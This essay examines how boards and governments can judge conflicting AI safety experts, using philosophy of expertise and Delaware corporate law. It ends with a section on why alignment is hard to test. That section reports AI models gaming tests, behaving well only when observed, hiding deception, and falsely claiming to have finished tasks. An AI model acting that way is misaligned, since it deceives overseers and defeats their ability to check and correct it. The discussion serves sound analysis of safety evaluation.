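# Who Should Hold Authority over AI Safety Decisions When Expertise Is Hard to Verify

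## What is being decided, and why is it hard to know whom to trust?

An AI safety decision is a decision to start, continue, restrict, release or withdraw an advanced AI model based on its risks. Company boards and executives make many of these decisions, and governments make some. Few of these decision-makers can judge the technical evidence themselves, so they rely on researchers, who disagree, sometimes about whether a serious danger exists at all. These decisions raise two old questions. Philosophers since Plato have asked how a layperson can recognise an expert, and political theorists have asked what gives anyone the right to decide for others.

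### A director's vote

In a hypothetical case, a woman who spent her career in shipping finance sits on the seven-member board of an AI company. The board is voting on whether to release a new model to paying customers. Her six colleagues are evenly split, so she has the deciding vote. Three want to release it now, and three want six more months of testing, although a competitor expects to release a similar product by then.

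Two researchers have briefed the board. Both have doctorates from respected universities, long publication lists and years of running teams at large laboratories. The optimist calls the risk negligible, because in several thousand trials the model did what its users asked and nothing else. The pessimist calls the risk grave. She accepts the results of the trials but thinks they prove little, since a model that could tell a trial from real use might behave well only in the trial. The optimist answers that his team searched the model's internal computations for signs of this and found none. The pessimist replies that his method would have missed them.

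The director understands nearly every sentence here, but she does not know whether the method would have missed anything, and her vote depends on that. Rereading the briefing papers will not help her find out. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) lists what a person in her position usually lacks: some of the expert's premises, the ability to judge how well those premises support the conclusion, and knowledge of the objections that might defeat it.

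The researchers disagree about alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. The model is a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time.

### Which decisions can a company take back?

A board may face this kind of question at points other than release, and a mistake is more serious at some points than at others.

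| Decision | What the company can still undo | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model, or continue training it | It can stop the training and delete the result | The money and time it has spent |
| Use the model internally | It can switch the model off | Whatever the model has already done in the company's systems, until someone finds it |
| Release it through the company's own servers | It can restrict access or end it | Harm that users or the model did in the meantime |
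| Publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Almost nothing | Every copy that others have downloaded |
| Withdraw a model | It can restore access later | Losses to customers who depended on it |

The sharpest distinction is between a model kept on the company's servers and one whose weights anyone can download. Once a developer publishes the weights, nobody can contain the model, and others can retrain it to get around its safeguards, as the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* warns. Withdrawing the model then removes it only from the developer's own website.

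The director's board proposes the milder kind of release, and it could still cut customers off in an emergency if someone noticed it. The board could also release the model with restrictions, though attackers can get past them. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) estimated that sophisticated attackers get past a model's safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts.

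The board can release a model later but cannot reverse the harm from a bad release. This is a reason to wait, but a weaker one than it seems. Bengio also found that models with published weights trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year, so one company's restraint may only delay the arrival of a capability. Whether that delay is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the capability is, so the director still has to decide which of her two researchers to trust.

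### Experts and novices

A novice here is anyone who must rely on experts in a field because they cannot judge its claims directly. The director is a novice about alignment, as a minister or a billionaire might be, and both researchers would be novices about ship mortgages. In principle, she could study alignment until she no longer needed the researchers, but Goldman assumes that time, cost or ability will prevent a novice from doing this before she has to decide. That assumption is safe here because the vote is on Thursday.

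An expert is harder to define. Goldman defines one as someone who has many true beliefs about a field and the skills to work out true answers to new questions in it. He distinguishes this from a reputational expert, who is widely believed to be an expert, correctly or not. Grundmann, in *Experts*, objects that a man who knows no mathematics could meet a standard like Goldman's by phoning a brilliant friend with each question. He prefers to define experts by the evidence they have and their skill in reasoning from it, but he keeps Goldman's requirement that an expert be good in absolute terms as well as better than most people. Franz Gall, the founder of phrenology, knew more than almost anyone about reading character from the shape of the skull, but he was not an expert by this standard because nobody can read character that way.

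That requirement matters to the director because she has been assuming that one of the two researchers must know the answer. Perhaps neither does, and even the best-informed people on this question are not good enough at it to deserve her trust. She couldn't tell from the researchers' doctorates or confidence, which would be the same either way.

Both researchers are experts, so the director isn't trying to spot a fraud. They easily meet Goldman's weaker definition of an expert, which requires a thorough knowledge of the evidence and positions in a field and includes people whose own conclusions are largely wrong. But as *Expert authority and its assessment* (2025) points out, a person's authority on a particular question depends on how well-founded her belief about that question is, and general expertise does not guarantee this. Checking the researchers' degrees would only confirm the general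 expertise that the director already knew they had.

Trusting people by default does not help either. Some philosophers, including Tyler Burge, hold that people may accept what others tell them unless they have a stronger reason not to. Goldman replies that this principle fails when two speakers contradict each other. The director may start out equally entitled to believe the optimist and the pessimist, but she cannot end up believing both.

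### Two kinds of authority

A good doctor and a judge both have authority, but of different kinds. A doctor's diagnosis gives the patient a reason to believe something, while a judge's order gives people a reason to do something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Authority* (2004) calls these theoretical and practical authority. This report uses "epistemic authority" for standing that gives others reason to believe what a person says on a subject, and "decision authority" for the recognised power to make a decision that binds others.

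The director has decision authority but no epistemic authority on this subject. Suppose her company is a Delaware corporation. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board manages the company's business or directs its management, and a majority of the directors present at a valid meeting can act for the whole board. The statute requires directors to be human beings and lets the company add other qualifications in its charter or bylaws, but it contains no test of knowledge. So if she votes yes, the engineers have a reason to release the model but no new reason to think it safe, because a vote by seven people, most of whom could not follow the briefing, is not evidence about the model.

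Suppose the pessimist is right, and for good reasons. She then knows what the board most needs to know, but she has no vote. It is also doubtful that she has epistemic authority for the director. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) adopts a definition from the philosopher Christoph Jäger, under which A is an epistemic authority for B only if B correctly believes that A is in a much better position to know and is able and willing to help. The director has no such belief about the pessimist in particular, so her knowledge doesn't help the director.

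Decision authority has its own limits. Many philosophers hold that a legitimate directive is binding whatever its content, so the engineers should act on the board's vote because the board took it, not because they agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates how far this might reach with a manager whose instruction can override an employee's opinion that another task would be more efficient, but not the objection that the work is dangerous or immoral. An engineer who believes the pessimist has that objection. Authority that people obey because they think it is rightful also differs from authority that is rightful. The board plainly has the first kind, but corporate law does not settle whether seven people chosen by shareholders should be deciding about a risk to everyone else.

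Corporate law does not help her choose between the researchers, either. Under § 141 of the Delaware Code, she is "fully protected" when she relies in good faith on people whose expert competence she reasonably believes in, if someone chose them with reasonable care. She could reasonably believe that either researcher is competent. According to *The Delaware Way*, a guide on the state's website, Delaware courts do not second-guess a decision that a board without conflicts of interest made carefully and in good faith, even if it later proves unwise. Directors must review information from management critically. Courts consider how long the directors had, what they read and whether they took expert advice, and step in only for gross negligence. A director can do all of this well without finding out who is right. These rules suit ordinary business risk, where shareholders want directors to take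 chances and the shareholders bear any loss, but they are a poor guide to a danger that falls mostly on people outside the company.

### Who judges the judges?

The director could hire a third researcher to advise her on which of the other two to believe, but she is no better at judging a third alignment researcher than she was at judging the optimist and the pessimist. She could ask the head of a university department to recommend an adviser. But some heads of department know little about alignment, and others have friends and favourite theories, so she would need someone who understands the field to tell her whether this one is a good judge of alignment researchers. Each judge needs a further judge, in a series with no natural end that philosophers call a regress.

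Universities face a version of this problem. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen borrows Elijah Millgram's example of a dean who has to approve an appointment outside the dean's own field. The dean relies on the department, whose members often don't assess the candidate's work directly either. They count peer-reviewed publications, so they rely on the judgement of reviewers in the candidate's sub-field, whom the dean will probably never meet.

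Courts face the same difficulty under more pressure, because they have to reach a verdict. A jury hears experts because it lacks their knowledge, so it cannot easily tell which of two conflicting experts is giving the more complete and honest account. Saks (2023) calls this the "expert dilemma" and notes that American judges may appoint their own experts. But the judge then has to choose an expert, just as the director had to choose an adviser. Martini (2015), in *The Paradox Of Proof And Scientific Expertise*, thinks American courts have avoided the question of who is an expert. From 1923 they asked whether the science behind testimony had won general acceptance in its field. After a Supreme Court ruling in 1993, they asked judges to assess whether the expert's methods were reliable. But the court called the expert because it could not assess such things, and Martini cites a 2001 survey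 in which many judges lacked the scientific literacy that the task seems to require.

To go with the majority of experts, the director must already know who the experts are, a problem Grundmann points out. He proposes trusting science as an institution to select competent members, as long as it keeps to its own standards of openness, competition and independence. That may be the best a layperson can do in physics or medicine. But here the director would have to judge whether alignment research keeps to those standards, and alignment researchers are the people best placed to tell her.

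The director might also ask an AI model. Lange argues that some AI systems are reliable enough that users should defer to them by default, but only on questions within the domain where someone has validated the system. So before the director deferred to the model, someone would need to have shown that it predicts well which new models will do harm, and she would need to know whether that person's work was good.

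A chain of judges is harmless when it ends in a result that anyone can see. Passengers cannot check an aeronautical engineer's calculations, but planes rarely crash, and Nguyen thinks this gives outsiders reason to trust the profession and the licences it grants. The director would need a similarly visible result to trust forecasts about unreleased models.

### Two questions, and what happens when one has no answer

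The director's case leaves open whom to believe and who may decide, and answering one question does not settle the other. If the optimist turned out to be a much better scientist, that would be a reason to believe him about the model. Showing that he should have the vote would take a further argument, because knowing more does not by itself give anyone the right to decide.

In practice, though, the two affect each other. Imagine that the company built bridges and its majority shareholder wanted to open one against the engineers' advice. Inspectors could check the load calculations, and insurers could hire their own engineers, who would probably get the same numbers. Outsiders' ability to check what the engineers know limits the shareholder's power. With the AI model, a shareholder who dislikes the pessimist's conclusion can point to the optimist, whose credentials are just as good, and nobody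 can show the board that the optimist is the wrong expert to trust.

Under the Delaware Code, holders of a majority of the voting shares can also generally remove a director with or without cause, except on some boards with staggered terms and at some companies with special voting rules. The outside experts that directors may safely rely on are those selected "by or on behalf of the corporation", so whoever controls the company has considerable influence over who gives the advice as well as who votes on it.

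Nobody here has to be acting in bad faith. The shareholder may sincerely find the optimist more convincing, and may even be right. But someone must have the power to decide by Thursday's vote, and if nobody can show by argument whose judgement should prevail, the decision tends to stay with whoever already had the means to make it. In this company, those means come from ownership. Elsewhere they could just as easily come from a minister's office or a donor's funding of the researchers.

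## How can an outsider tell which expert to believe?

Goldman calls the director's difficulty the novice/two-expert problem. Scientists can judge one another more easily because they can compare a colleague's claims with what they already know about the subject. The director doesn't trust her own opinions about alignment enough to do the same.

The philosopher John Hardwig concluded that a layperson's trust in an expert is always blind. Goldman thinks this goes too far. The director may not understand the pessimist's reasons for calling the model dangerous, but she may have her own reasons for thinking those reasons are good. Goldman suggests five sources for her own reasons: the arguments as they appear to the novice, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people who are expert at judging experts, evidence of interests and biases, and track records.

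The philosopher Neil Levy doubts that any of the five will help a true novice. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), he argues that applying them well takes expertise the novice lacks. His objection is stronger against some of them than against others.

### Judging a debate without following it

Goldman divides an expert's statements into esoteric ones, which only people in the field can assess, and exoteric ones, which outsiders can check. The director can check the optimist's statement that his team ran several thousand trials by asking to see the logs. But she has to decide whether to take his word that the team's search of the model's internal computations would have found any hidden tendency to misbehave. Her vote depends almost entirely on esoteric statements like this one.

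The director can still watch how the two experts argue. Suppose the pessimist rebuts every piece of evidence the optimist offers, and the optimist never rebuts the pessimist's. Although the director cannot tell whether the rebuttals are sound, Goldman thinks she may infer that the pessimist probably knows more and so is more likely to be right. He calls this advantage "dialectical superiority" and says it means more than skill in debate.

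To a novice, though, the two look much the same. Goldman warns that well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. Levy expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a genuine expert every time, unless the expert is also a skilled debater. Scoring the debate also penalises candour. A researcher who admits that she has no answer to an objection tells the board something useful but loses points for it. A debate can expose someone who has not done the reading, but that doesn't help the director, because both of her researchers have.

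### How much is agreement worth?

The director could consult more people. Suppose she starts out thinking the model as likely to be safe as unsafe. Suppose too that any expert who examines it will say "safe" with probability 0.7 if it is safe and 0.3 if it is not. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, each independent "safe" multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. One expert moves her from even odds to 7 to 3, which is a probability of 70%. Five experts who judge independently move her much further:

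(0.7/0.3)⁵ ≈ 69.2, and 69.2/(69.2 + 1) ≈ 98.6%

Suppose only one of the five experts examined the model and the other four repeat whatever she says. Once she has said "safe," they would say it whether or not the model is safe, so each of them multiplies the odds by 1. The director should therefore be 70% confident that the model is safe, the same as after hearing only her.

| What the director hears | Probability that the model is safe |
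|---|---|
| One expert says "safe" | 70% |
| Five independent experts say "safe" | 98.6% |
| One expert says "safe" and four others always copy her | 70% |
| One expert says "safe" and four others agree, each of whom copies her half the time and otherwise judges alone | 87% |
| One expert and her four copiers say "safe", and two independent experts say "unsafe" | 30% |

If five experts say the model is safe but count as only one opinion because they are not independent, two independent dissenters still make it more likely that the model is unsafe. Goldman makes the same point without the numbers, arguing that a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable or more independent of each other.

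Goldman also shows that even a follower who echoes the leader only 40% of the time adds no evidence if he is as likely to echo her when she is wrong as when she is right. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. A colleague's agreement counts as further evidence only if he is more likely to agree with the leader when she is right than when she is wrong. For example, he might run his own experiment or check her reasoning for objections she had missed.

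The philosopher David Coady thinks that Goldman gives followers too little credit. In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2006) rejects the principle that an opinion adds no evidence if it depends on someone else's, and offers a qualified defence of counting how many experts are on each side. His example, as Alves and Posselt recount it in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, is a weather forecaster whom many sensible people trust because they know how well she has done before. They may be good judges of meteorologists even if they are poor meteorologists themselves. Alexandra (2014), in *What to Believe Now*, a review of Coady's book of that name, finds the point persuasive and applies it to climate change. Even if most climate scientists took their conclusion from a few colleagues, they are well placed to know which colleagues are competent, so their choice of whom to believe is itself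 evidence.

We can use the director's figures to estimate how much such a choice might be worth as evidence. Suppose the leading expert is equally likely to be a good judge of models, who is right 90% of the time, or a guesser, who is right half the time. On average she is right 70% of the time, as before. If her four followers can always tell a good judge from a guesser and would follow only a good judge, their following her shows that she is a good judge. The probability that the model is safe then rises from 70% to 90%. This is still well short of 98.6%, and having four hundred followers of the same kind would not raise it further.

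Coady and Goldman may disagree less than they seem to, because followers who choose their leader well are more likely to end up agreeing with someone who is right, and so they pass Goldman's own test. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* distinguishes these followers from blind ones by asking whether an outsider could have predicted the agreement. If a student copies his neighbour's answer in a logic exam without thinking, anyone who knows this can predict his answer from hers, so his answer adds no evidence to hers. If he first made sure that she was good at logic, he might have copied somebody else, so his choosing her is some evidence that her answer is right.

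Opinions can also be dependent when nobody copies anybody. Barnett imagines a woman who tells the sex of chickens by their head movements, while millions of other people go by the way the birds strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time. When she says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, the two answers are about equally likely to be right, because the millions have all applied one method to one bird. Five laboratories that ran the same safety test on the director's model would similarly be applying one method to one model, however honestly each ran it.

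This arithmetic requires the director to know who depends on whom, and how, which Levy argues she can't. Scientists rightly rely on each other all the time. A biologist accepts much of evolutionary theory on trust and gives up on a line of research because colleagues have abandoned it. How much of this reliance is healthy varies from field to field, and it takes an insider to tell when it has gone too far. People who reject a scientific consensus therefore tend to admit that it exists but attribute it to groupthink, a charge that outsiders find hard to assess. The director can still ask each researcher which tests he ran himself, whose results he relied on, and what would have made him disagree. The answers would not give her exact probabilities, but they might show that only two opinions on a panel of five were independent.

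### Credentials and money

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement among experts. Examiners award a doctorate when they think the candidate has mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental. If the examiners share a mistake, their graduates will probably share it too. In long disputes, both sides also tend to include people with impressive credentials. Levy mentions Frederick Seitz, a president of the US National Academy of Sciences who became an ally of campaigns to cast doubt on mainstream science. If the director turned to a specialist in rating experts, the director would still have to judge which specialist to trust.

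Financial interests are easier for an outsider to see. Goldman cites a 1999 study in which Mark Friedberg and colleagues compared published reports on new cancer drugs. They found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap does not prove that anyone distorted a result, because companies may mostly pay for studies of drugs they already expect to do well. But a reader who knew only who had funded each study would still have good reason to give less weight to favourable conclusions in the company-funded ones. Goldman advises that a novice with nothing else to go on should prefer an expert with no stake in the answer to one who has something to gain from it.

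The director is unlikely to find a disinterested expert. Suppose the optimist owns shares in the company, and the pessimist's laboratory depends on grants from donors who fear AI. Levy points out that climate sceptics accuse climate scientists of this kind of bias, and the scientists do need grants and care about prestige. He thinks a novice cannot judge which side's interests distort its work more. That seems too strong. The director spent her career in finance and can see that a large shareholding is a bigger stake than a research grant, though she cannot see how much either stake has biased the research.

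A bias that runs through a whole field is harder still to detect. Goldman suggests that researchers who compete with neighbouring fields for funds may habitually overstate their evidence to outsiders. Everyone the director consults would then lean the same way, and she would mistake their shared bias for agreement.

The director can at least separate what the experts know from what they prefer. *What Do Experts Know* warns that opinions people offer as expertise often contain things from outside the expert's field, such as values. When the optimist recommends release, he combines an estimate of the danger with a view about how much danger is worth accepting to beat a competitor. He has no more expertise than the director on the second matter, so she can ask him for the estimate alone.

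### Track records and the chance to learn

Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence. But if the director cannot judge the pessimist's answers now, it is not clear how she could judge the ones from five years ago. Goldman's solution is that a statement can begin as esoteric, meaning only experts can judge it, and become exoteric, meaning anyone can. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone standing there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. If the same astronomer's predictions keep turning out right, people who know no astronomy can conclude that she knows something they do not.

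A short record of correct yes-or-no answers is weak evidence of expertise. Someone who answers by tossing a coin will get at least seven out of ten right about 17% of the time. Goldman's better examples are successes at tasks with a huge number of possible wrong answers, like choosing the one medicine among thousands that cures a patient, or working out the steps that land a spacecraft on the moon. Once a few experts have proved themselves this way, outsiders can extend that trust to the students those experts train and the colleagues they vouch for.

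Levy replies with the example of a mechanic. If a driver's new brake pads work, that shows that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. To find that out, someone would have to assign many drivers to mechanics at random and compare the results. Similarly, if a safety researcher persuades a company to delay a release and nothing goes wrong, the board cannot tell whether the delay was necessary. Even experts may be unable to tell whether a past prediction was right. Although deaths are among the easiest things to count, Levy notes that experts still disagree about whether the recession that began in 2008 raised or lowered death rates.

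He adds that a clear track record usually ends a dispute, so ongoing disputes are mostly those that records could not settle. This argument is strong for long public controversies but weaker for the director's two researchers, because perhaps nobody has ever scored their old forecasts.

Where there is no track record to check, an outsider can ask whether an expert has ever been in a position to learn. Daniel Kahneman had spent decades documenting errors of judgement, and Gary Klein had studied professionals whose quick judgements were often excellent, but in their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they largely agreed on when to trust professional intuition. Skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to contain reliable cues, and long practice with prompt, unambiguous feedback so that people can learn what the cues mean. Firefighters and doctors work in fairly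 regular environments. People who pick individual stocks or make long-range political forecasts do not, and decades of experience teach them little that helps with the next prediction. A regular environment can still involve chance. Poker players never know the next card, but they can learn to play well because good play wins more often over time.

Both conditions have to hold, and they are connected. Larrick and Feiler observe in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience gives accurate feedback only if the task is predictable. Someone in an unpredictable field still sees how their decisions turn out, but may learn false lessons from the results.

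This test is useful to a novice because it relies on the expert's working life instead of her claims. The director can ask each researcher how soon he finds out when he is wrong, and how many times that has happened. An engineer who has watched hundreds of software updates fail within hours of release probably has good intuition about the next one. He may have none about a rare disaster he has never seen, and he may not notice the difference. The test applies only to intuition, not to calculation. Astronomers, for example, can predict the eclipse of 2130 without having had feedback on it, because their theory has passed so many other tests.

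### When only experts can recognise experts

Nguyen asks what happens in a field where none of this is available, which he calls a cognitive island. Such a field has no test of expertise whose results an outsider could understand, and no links to another field that has one. Axe-throwing is not a cognitive island, because anyone can hand a supposed expert an axe and point at a target. Particle physics has no such test, since most people could not tell a good result from nonsense. But it isn't an island either, because nuclear engineers rely on its results and everyone can see that reactors work.

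Nguyen's most plausible examples of islands are morality and art appreciation. He also describes near-islands, or "cognitive swamps", where tests exist but are obscure or slow to arrive. His example is high finance before the mortgage crash, when outsiders could hardly check what the specialists were doing. Whether AI alignment is an island, a swamp or neither depends on which of its claims an outsider can test.

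The philosopher Michael Cholbi concluded that moral experts' advice is useless to everybody, because novices cannot identify the experts and experts do not need the advice. His conclusion would apply to every field where it takes expertise to recognize an expert. Nguyen replies that most people are neither complete novices nor complete experts. He imagines a friend who reaches in moments the moral conclusions that take him a month, so he can sensibly rely on her when he has to decide today. He also imagines a man who knows he misjudges which jokes will offend people, and who defers on this to a friend whose judgement has proved sound on matters he can check.

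Nguyen argues that a person can use these means to recognise someone better than himself, and need not count every disagreement as the other person's mistake. He gives the example of an academic adviser who keeps producing arguments that change his student's mind. If the student regularly finds that his first thoughts look naive afterwards, he has reason to think that the adviser understands more than he does.

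All of these people start with some competence. Nguyen accepts that a complete novice on an island cannot find the experts, and the director is close to being a novice on alignment. Nguyen also argues, drawing on the philosopher Sarah McGrath, that islands cannot have what he calls a public licence, a way of ranking experts that people on different sides of a dispute would accept. Libertarians and progressives may agree on who is an economist and still disagree about which economists are good. In the same way, the three members of the director's board who want to release the model and the three who want to wait could each choose an arbitrator in good faith, and neither group would have reason to accept the other's choice.

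People with a little competence face a different danger, which Nguyen calls a runaway echo chamber. It arises when someone relies on experts to check his beliefs, uses those same beliefs to choose the experts, and has no independent way to discover that he has chosen badly. A minister might half believe, for example, that fears about AI are science fiction. He interviews several advisers and appoints the one who seems most sensible to him, who naturally shares his view. She recommends two colleagues, whom he also finds sensible. A year later everyone he consults agrees with him, and he is far more confident than when he started. On Barnett's account he has learned almost nothing, because anyone who knew how he chose his advisers could have predicted what they would tell him. The same process could make a minister who half believed that AI will kill everyone just as confident of that view.

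Neither minister has to be lazy or dishonest. Nguyen contrasts his example with the echo chamber that Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella described around the broadcaster Rush Limbaugh and Fox News, where the people in charge worked to make their audience distrust every other source. A runaway echo chamber doesn't require that effort. Each minister's original error grows because he consults widely and takes advice, as ministers should.

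One possible escape is to stop filtering and listen to everybody. Bert Baumgaertner tried this in computer models and found that it worked only if confident people were more often right. Otherwise, the most entrenched beliefs spread. Nguyen considers runaway echo chambers inescapable on a true island. But he says that perfect islands may not exist, and anywhere else the process continues only if there is no outside check. A minister would have a way out if he could find one prediction on which his advisers and their critics differed, and whose outcome he could see for himself.

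### Follow the consensus or follow the argument?

Some people think the director should stop weighing arguments altogether. Their position, often called epistemic modesty, starts from ordinary cases. A man who notices that none of his neighbours has put out the rubbish should suspect that he has the wrong day. A student who thinks he has found a mistake in a textbook has usually misunderstood it. Proponents apply the same reasoning to nearly every question. They try to work out what the relevant experts would conclude if each took proper account of what the others know, and they adopt that conclusion. They give their own impression of the arguments no more weight than that of anyone else who is equally well informed.

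Their critics reply that an idealised consensus still leaves plenty of room to choose which experts to follow. Most theologians say that God exists and most philosophers say he doesn't, but most philosophers of religion say he does. A person who wants a particular answer can generally find a group of experts that gives it. The director could defer to computer scientists in general, or to alignment researchers, who know more about the question but may have entered the field because they were already worried.

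Deference can also hide the information that makes a consensus worth following. Suppose experts announce their views one after another, and each has run one private test that is right 70% of the time. The first two experts' tests point to "safe", and they say so. The third expert's test points to "unsafe", but she can infer the first two results, so she sensibly says "safe" as well. Everyone after her is in the same position. A hundred experts may end up agreeing because of two tests, even if most of the other ninety-eight pointed the other way. Economists call this an information cascade, and Coady, though sympathetic to majorities, uses their work to show what is right in Goldman's worry about dependence. A modest person can fairly reply that each expert should publish her own test result and defer only when she decides what to believe, since the cascade happens because experts report their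 beliefs without their results.

People with good general habits of reasoning have sometimes out-predicted specialists, notably in forecasting tournaments about world politics, which gives outsiders some reason to judge the arguments for themselves. Levy doubts that most people should do so. Philosophers call it "epistemic trespassing" when a physicist overrules epidemiologists on the basis of his own reading, and they generally treat his verdict as unreliable. Levy argues that a novice who picks a winner between two experts is doing the same thing with fewer qualifications. By that reasoning, the board should be even warier of a shipping financier's opinion on alignment than of a physicist's opinion on epidemics.

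Neither policy would help the director much by Thursday, because the experts she might defer to are split and she cannot follow their argument. Levy himself suggests abandoning the problem as Goldman posed it. He agrees that people use Goldman's five kinds of evidence, but he thinks they use them to extend trust they already have. Someone who distrusts the major universities will check credentials as carefully as someone who trusts them, and still choose a different professor. Better checking would not bring the two to agree, because they started out trusting different institutions.

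This may slightly underrate the evidence. Levy concedes that Goldman's criteria filter out some bad experts, and by his own account the disputes in which they worked best are over, so nobody cites them. But it is an uncomfortably plausible description of the director's week. She will probably believe whichever researcher is recommended by people she trusted before she heard of alignment. After some years on the board, those people are likely to include the company's managers.

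Levy wants to improve the signals that novices see. When towns grew too large for buyers to know sellers personally, governments passed laws and merchants formed trade associations and stock exchanges so that strangers could trade safely. He wants similar measures for knowledge, to give reliable news sources a wider reach and make real experts more visible than charlatans. He admits that this will be hard to do without giving governments, companies or individuals too much power, which they will be tempted to abuse. Whoever designed such signals would also need to know which experts were reliable, and would be a novice too in a field where outsiders cannot check.

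## Why is expertise in AI alignment so hard to check?

The director of a car company can judge her experts more easily than the director of the AI company can. Her engineers crash cars into walls and drive new models on quiet roads, and the results predict fairly well what will happen in traffic. If they miss a fault, some accidents follow, the company recalls and redesigns the car, and she learns which engineer was wrong about the brakes. Holden Karnofsky, who helped found the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, makes this comparison in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, on his blog Cold Takes. He wishes AI safety research worked the same way but thinks that in important respects it does not. Whether alignment is a cognitive island, where only experts can recognise experts, depends on how much of it resembles testing cars.

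### What does a clean test leave open?

Suppose the optimist's team ran 3,000 trials without a failure. If the trials were a fair sample of how customers will use the model, the director can be about 95% confident that it misbehaves less than once in a thousand uses, because a model that misbehaved that often would pass all 3,000 trials only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The calculation doesn't hold if the trials differ from real use in a way that affects the model's behaviour. Karnofsky describes four problems of this kind.

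He names one after Lance Armstrong, who won the Tour de France seven times while officials disqualified many of his rivals for doping. Years later, investigators concluded that he had led an elaborate doping scheme himself. Suppose researchers catch a model deceiving its users, adjust the training, and catch it less often afterwards. The model may have become more honest, but it may instead have become better at lying, or learned to lie only where nobody is likely to notice. The researchers would catch fewer lies in each case, and they can't directly count the ones they miss.

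A model might also behave well only while people can switch it off. Volkswagen similarly programmed diesel engines to turn on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxide. Karnofsky guesses that regulators caught Volkswagen partly by testing cars on the road. Nobody should run the equivalent test on an AI model, because it would mean giving the model a real chance to take control.

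Karnofsky also worries about systems that nobody has built yet. Researchers who want to know how a very capable model might deceive its overseers have to study weaker ones, like doctors who can experiment only on mice. This has become less of a problem since he wrote in 2022, when he knew of few models that seemed to deceive their supervisors at all. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites tests by the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI on coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Researchers can now study models that misbehave, but they still have none that is far more capable than people in every respect. Karnofsky compares preparing for such a model to preparing for first contact with extraterrestrials. Methods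 that had worked on every earlier model might stop working without any outward sign.

Testing is still useful. A failed test is often easy to interpret, because it shows something the model will do. Clean results are harder to interpret, and a board voting on a release sees mostly clean results, because the developer has usually trained away the failures it found.

### The first critical try

Engineers often earn trust by failing in small ways and correcting themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the field's most pessimistic writers, argues in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) that alignment researchers will not be able to do this when it matters most. Above some level of capability, a misaligned AI system could kill everyone. Below that level, developers can make mistakes, study them and try again. The first time they run a system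 above it, which he calls the "first critical try", their methods have to work, because nobody would be left to correct a mistake.

People sometimes succeed in building things that have to work the first time by testing the parts beforehand, but Yudkowsky further claims that tests on weak AI systems will not carry over to strong ones. A sufficiently capable system would have options that no earlier one had, such as defeating its overseers, and problems that depend on those options would already be dangerous when they first appeared. A system that had learned to look more aligned than it was would also hide its other faults. If capabilities rose quickly, many problems could appear at about the same time. Developers could try to provoke these problems in weaker models, but they would have to guess which problems to provoke and find solutions that still worked in stronger ones.

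Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied the same year in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agrees that developers must get the critical try right. But he says Yudkowsky often goes from there to claiming that they can learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures, which Christiano rejects. Researchers can build toy versions of alignment failures, and they can set standards for understanding a model's internal workings and see that current methods fall short. Christiano also expects developers to keep training models as capabilities rise gradually, so he sees no need for a single jump from weak systems to strong ones.

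Yudkowsky's rough guess is that about half of the alignment problems of a superintelligent system will first appear only after models start to feign good behaviour. Christiano answers that researchers can study feigning in advance. If they fail to solve it, he argues, they will miss the other problems, but the feigning alone would be fatal anyway. If they solve it, they can see the other problems and work on them.

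People often settle disagreements about method slowly, by seeing whose approach fails. But Christiano concedes that companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so the failure that would settle this disagreement may come too late to be useful. He concludes that this makes "the institutional problem vastly harder" but has a much smaller effect on the scientific problem. A research team could be making real progress, and know it, while the board has seen no event that proves it.

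A researcher's track record, which Goldman thought might be a novice's best evidence of expertise, can cover only the models that came before the critical one. A researcher who was right about all the earlier models could still be wrong about that one.

### Can an untestable warning be expertise?

If nobody can check the decisive prediction in time, a sceptic may ask why the people who make it should count as experts. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published by the AI company Mechanize, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) raise this objection against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. They ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about earlier systems, not for a hostile superintelligence as proof, and complain that the book offers parables. They say that when models turn out friendly, Yudkowsky and Soares always explain that their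 theory allowed for it, a method they call closer to theology than to science.

Barnett and colleagues compare the reasoning in Yudkowsky and Soares's book to suspicion of a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office. The cookies are consistent with both generosity and a plan to poison everyone, but nobody believes in the poisoning without specific evidence. Similarly, millions of people use AI models every day, often in situations that the training never covered, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everybody. Yudkowsky and Soares cite models that resorted to blackmail or cheated on coding tasks as signs of alien motives. Barnett and colleagues reply that such conduct is rare and distinctly human.

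They also deny that there will be only one try. They expect AI systems to pass through a middle range of power, like that of Microsoft, which is too powerful for anyone to switch off like a tool but cannot take over the world. In that range, they think developers can watch things go wrong and correct them, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

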